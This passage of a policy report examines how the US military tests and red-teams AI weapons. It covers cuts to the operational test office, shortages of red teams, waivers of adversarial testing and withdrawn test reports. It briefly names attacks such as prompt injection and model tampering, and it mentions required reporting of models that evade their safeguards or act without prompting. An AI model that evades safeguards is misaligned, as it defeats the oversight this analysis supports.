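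The losses were also uneven. By January 2026 the office's cyber programme had regained 9 of its 10 posts, but the land and expeditionary warfare area had 5 of its original 19. If that pattern lasts, the office will be better able to assess how a weapon withstands a cyberattack than how it handles armoured vehicles hidden under nets.

Contractors had kept the office's test data. GAO found that staff lost access to it for about two months when the contractors' work stopped. The office also lost secure rooms for classified work, where it would have to examine most realistic enemy equipment.

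The "middle tier of acquisition" is a faster route for prototypes and rapid fielding that bypasses many of the usual steps. GAO found that, as of February 2026, the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, or about 14 per cent, even though Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. Action officers feared that the services could use the route to avoid operational and live fire testing, but they did not cite a service that had done so. Many of these efforts may not need much oversight, but someone would have to review each one to know.

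GAO did not identify a weapon that reached troops with a fault the office would once have caught. Such a case would take time to come to light, and a smaller office is less likely to find it. Congress asked the office to report on the effects of its reorganisation within 60 days of the 2026 spending law's passage, but according to Military Times, it had not done so by May.

### Too few attackers

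An office that approves test plans can require a strong red team, but one has to be available. DOT&E reported in March 2026 that demand for adversarial cyber testing was growing and that the Pentagon needed more trained testers, cyber assessment teams and cyber red teams. Existing teams also need more expertise in several subjects, including the use of AI in computer attack and defence. DOT&E gave no figure for the shortage, and it plans to study how the recent cuts have affected the whole testing workforce. A shortage can disrupt a program's test schedule, as the F-35's missed cyber tests show.

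A red team for the drone would need people who understand machine learning, radio, armoured vehicles and computer security. Those people could instead work for a technology company or on a research programme such as DARPA's SABER. If only a few qualified teams exist, a programme manager who wants a quick test has a good excuse for using a weaker one, so the opponent can become too easy without anyone acting in bad faith.

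The Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI across the department, but its AI oversight is also short of staff. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, concerns responsible AI, the department's term for its effort to make AI safe and trustworthy enough for troops to adopt. Besides the unfilled posts in the division that leads this work, GAO found that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were incomplete in April 2026. Oliverio reported that the council that should settle disputes between offices did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said that other priorities, including guidance for generative AI, had taken up the division's time. GAO recommended filling the division's staffing needs and giving the council defined duties and regular meetings.

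The reporting structure adds to the problem. The CDAO, which contains this division, reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025. It now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also runs the new board that can waive testing rules.

### The Pentagon's case for speed

Hegseth has summarized the argument as "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is the chance that the Pentagon buys something that works badly. Operational risk is the chance that troops get hurt or lose because they lacked something useful. An office that judges only finished weapons will notice bad purchases far more often than harm from delays, because its test reports don't cover what happens to troops who are still waiting for equipment.

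The bridge example roughly illustrates the harm delay can do. Suppose eight of ten vehicles cross when the company has no drones, five cross when it has little-tested drones, and three cross when its drones have had six months of adaptive testing and repair. If the column attacks once a month, fielding the drones now stops 18 more vehicles during those six months than waiting does. After that, the tested drones stop two more vehicles per attack than the early ones, so they need nine further attacks to make up the difference. If engineers can improve the early drones in the meantime, the tested drones may never make it up.

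Early use also teaches things that a test range can't, because no programme office can make the real enemy too weak. The Department of War's January 2026 AI strategy calls for "continuous field experimentation", with feedback from operators within days, and treats cycle time as a decisive variable. Two of its seven priority projects bear directly on adaptive opponents. Swarm Forge pairs combat units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with and against AI, and Ender's Foundry builds faster simulation to keep ahead of enemies who use AI. Both could give testers better opponents than they have now.

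The old process was slow and repetitive. Clearing software for a military network commonly takes three to six months or longer, according to Courtney's guide for programme managers. The Army, Navy and Air Force don't have to accept each other's test results, so separate reviews can add months without testing the software against a stronger opponent.

The strategy's main tool against delay is the Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under the under secretary for research and engineering and can waive any requirement not set by law. It passes other obstacles up for a quick decision, which Air University says the deputy secretary makes. Congress requires operational testing of major programmes, so the board can't cancel it. But the detailed rules for attacking an AI model come from Manual 5000.101, which is department policy. On a plain reading, the board could therefore keep a drone's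 operational test but waive the attacks that make it hard. The strategy doesn't mention the manual or require the board to publish its waivers.

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to adopt only AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions. An enemy would try to create circumstances outside those conditions. The memorandum gave the Pentagon, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the director of national intelligence until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI. By early September, officials were also to have a plan for computing resources that included an AI test range,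 if Congress provides the money.

In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two former officials assess the memo fairly favorably. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, argues that it treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements. Under President Biden, a civilian standards body tested the most advanced models with the companies' consent, whereas the new policy moves testing into the national security agencies and makes assurance a condition of contracts. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change but doubts whether people will trust this administration to carry the policy out.

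### The critics' answer

Few critics defend the old pace. Kane and Chaudhry complain that the capacity to evaluate AI has not grown with its use. They add that the department missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority projects and said nothing about their status. Those demonstrations were supposed to show that rapid trials near the front were improving the technology.

Their objection that the June memorandum names no office responsible for assurance is partly unfair, because the memorandum directs the NSA and the intelligence director to write test methods. But it doesn't specify who must use those methods on a given system, or who may refuse a system that fails. They also describe the memorandum as requiring deployment within a month, but the published text calls for the newest models "without delay" and, unlike the January strategy, sets no number of days.

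*Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary on that strategy, argues that waivers turn oversight from a baseline into a "negotiable exception". If a board can waive red-teaming, managers no longer have to explain why a programme should skip it. Instead, the testers have to explain why it should stay, before they have found any weaknesses they could describe.

Learning from field use has the same gap as monitoring, because troops may never hear of the tanks a drone missed. The strategy bases future funding mainly on how much people use an AI system and how it affects missions. Both measures could look good while an enemy saved a new trick for a large attack.

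The enemy also learns from early use. In the bridge example, the enemy might capture an early drone after the first attack and learn how to get eight vehicles across again. The early drones would then stop three extra vehicles in six months instead of 18, and the tested drones, if they hold up, would make up the difference in their first attack. The enemy will capture tested drones too, but the red team should already have closed the easiest ways past them. Which calculation is right depends on how fast the enemy learns, and neither side has published an estimate of that for an AI weapon.

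The two positions conflict less if testing continues while troops use the drone. The troops could have their drones now, with limits and an expiry date, while a red team tests the same version at home. That takes more testers than the Pentagon has, so the staffing figures matter more to the argument than the general merits of speed. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* warns that without a strong office the department will have to rely on biased sources inside and outside the services, which have approved poor weapons before.

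### Who sees the results

By the end of July 2026, the office's annual reports were no longer on its public website. According to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, citing Bloomberg, the office's director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal of 25 years of unclassified reports. They were moved to a network open only to holders of a military access card, because other countries could use AI to work out American vulnerabilities from them. In a statement quoted by POGO, the Pentagon called the move "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture". Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported that Warren and Norcross demanded the reports' return in August. They point out in their letter that the law requires the office to give Congress an unclassified version of any report that is classified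 or restricted.

The Pentagon's reason is serious in this field, because a language model can search 25 years of reports for a recurring weakness in an afternoon. But withdrawing old reports does little to prevent such searches, because the files were still reachable on the same site in mid-August, although the links to them were gone, and POGO posted its own copies.

Secrecy also harms testing. Public reports let people outside the programme compare a contractor's claims with an independent finding, and they put pressure on the department to repair faults. Much of what the public knows about shortages of threat surrogates comes from these reports. The office could publish who attacked a system, how long they had, what access they started with and whether the unit completed its mission, while keeping the successful attack secret. An enemy would learn something from that, but far less than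 from a description of the net.

### Proposed regimes

GAO made no formal recommendations about the operational test office, but its questions for Congress suggest a modest reform. Lawmakers could add the faster acquisition route to the office's legal duties. They could also give the office its own data store and restore senior rank to its deputies, who used to deal with the services at roughly the level of a two-star general. These changes would restore the office's independence but would not address AI specifically.

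In 2023, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, published *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems for the Department of the Air Force*. The report urged the Air Force to name a general or senior civilian as its champion for testing AI, and to test each system continuously throughout its life. It also discussed how enemies could attack AI in operations. A champion could find money and people for red teams but would still belong to the service that buys the aircraft, so the proposal would improve the quality of the tests more than their independence.

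Courtney proposes tiered certification, with stricter evidence requirements for riskier systems, and adversarial security testing as part of operational testing. He argues that the Barrier Removal Board deals with obstacles one at a time after they appear, whereas a standing system could let one service accept another's results from the start. He also wants a list of each AI system's components, which would help testers find every weapon that uses a model with a newly discovered weakness. One risk of shared certification is that three services could all rely on the same weak test.

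Research institutes have concentrated on how to attack AI systems. Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute want to extend existing cyber red teams to AI, but those teams are already scarce. Researchers who studied AI agents in command and control proposed giving test evidence an expiry date, which addresses how often to test but not who should do it.

Congress has also acted, through the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. According to Courtney's summary, Section 1512 required a department-wide policy on AI security within 180 days, covering threats such as model tampering, prompt injection and extraction. Section 1533 called for a team drawn from several offices, by June 2026, to write standards and testing procedures for AI models. Warren and Norcross say that Section 904 tells the secretary to request enough money for the operational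 test office to do its job, and that the Pentagon is not complying. The 2027 act was unfinished in mid-October 2026, when the House had passed its version and a Senate committee had approved another, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. POGO (2026), which had sent Congress its own proposals, called the act "almost done".

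In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill on reporting by AI suppliers. As Vincent describes it, companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more would have to report on their security, who can access their models' parameters, and cases where a model evaded its safeguards or acted without prompting. They would have to certify every 90 days that the information was still accurate. They would also have to tell the Pentagon about thefts and similar incidents within 72 hours, and about serious weaknesses within seven days of judging them serious. These reports would help testers choose what to attack and when to retest. But suppliers can report only the weaknesses they know about, and the bill, at least as Vincent describes it, does not provide for a red team to look for others.

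| Regime | Who attacks | Who sees the results | How often | Who can stop fielding | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational test office | Service testers, under plans the office approves | The secretary and Congress, and the public until mid-2026 | Mainly before full production | The secretary, once the office has reported | In force, with fewer staff |
| January 2026 strategy | Experimenting units and the real enemy | Senior officials, monthly | Continuously | Senior officials, mainly through funding | In force |
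| June 2026 memorandum | Testers using standard methods | Not specified | Not specified | Commanders and agency heads | Methods due in October 2026 |
| 2026 defence act, section 1533 | Not specified in Courtney's summary | The department | Not specified in Courtney's summary | Not specified in Courtney's summary | Team due by June 2026 |
| National Academies | Air Force testers | Air Force leaders | Continuously | The Air Force | Proposed in 2023 |
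| Courtney | Security testers, within operational testing | All the services | According to risk | Each service's authorities | Proposed in 2026 |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Nobody, as suppliers report on themselves | The Pentagon | Every 90 days, and after incidents | No new power reported | Proposed in October 2026 |

The operational test office is the only one of these regimes where production must legally wait for an outsider's report. It is poorly suited to software that changes every month, because its strongest power applies only once, before full production. The newer regimes fit the pace of AI better, but they either let the people who want to field the system choose the attacker or assign that choice to no one.

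A workable combination would let the programme run the frequent tests, such as the overnight regression suite, while an outside office picked the attackers for a smaller number of adaptive trials. Permission to use the system would lapse if no such trial took place by a set date. The outside office would not need the power to stop use, because a commander who wanted to continue would have to ask for an extension. For this to work, the law would have to protect the expiry date from waivers, and the office would need enough red teams to hold the trials on time, since the date would soon have little effect if it fell behind.

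### Britain, NATO and China

Britain has no counterpart to DOT&E with a legal duty to report test results to its legislature. The Ministry of Defence's main rules are in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a directive from November 2024. It makes named senior officers responsible for AI in each part of the ministry and requires senior officials or ministers to approve the riskiest projects. It is clearer than the American documents about who can stop a system from being fielded, but gives less detail on who plays the enemy in tests. The ministry doesn't routinely publish its test results.

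The best public example of British practice comes from trials with Australia and the United States under the AUKUS security partnership. In April 2023, the three countries flew drones together over southern England to detect and track military vehicles, and retrained the AI models during the flights. Later that year, in South Australia, testers attacked autonomous ground vehicles with electronic warfare, lasers and interference with their positioning signals. The governments said the trial helped to find and fix vulnerabilities. They did not publish how often the attacks worked or whether the attackers could change their methods between runs, so outsiders can't tell how adaptive the opponent was.

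NATO members remain responsible for testing most of their own weapons, and the alliance itself has fewer to test. In 2023, a NATO review board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI. NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 calls for an alliance-wide network for testing and validating AI. The alliance also buys systems for its own headquarters, and in 2025 it acquired a version of the Maven targeting system for its military command. NATO announced that the purchase had taken six months and praised the speed, but did not describe an adversarial test. That is weak evidence of whether one took place, because military buyers seldom publicize such tests.

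In a series of exercises in 2014 at the Zhurihe training base in Inner Mongolia, the Chinese military's opposing force defeated six of seven visiting brigades, and state media reported the losses. This suggests that the leadership is willing to let the opposing force win in training, at least when it wants to expose weaknesses. The exercises don't show how the Chinese military tests AI systems before fielding them, and state media may have reported the defeats as part of a campaign to make units train harder.

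Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found experts worried about data, testing and the trustworthiness of military AI. The articles give the opinions of individual writers, who may want more funding for their institutes, and don't describe how China tests its systems. No public Chinese source is as detailed as the American manuals or DOT&E's annual reports, so a claim that China tests its military AI more or less rigorously than the United States would be a guess.
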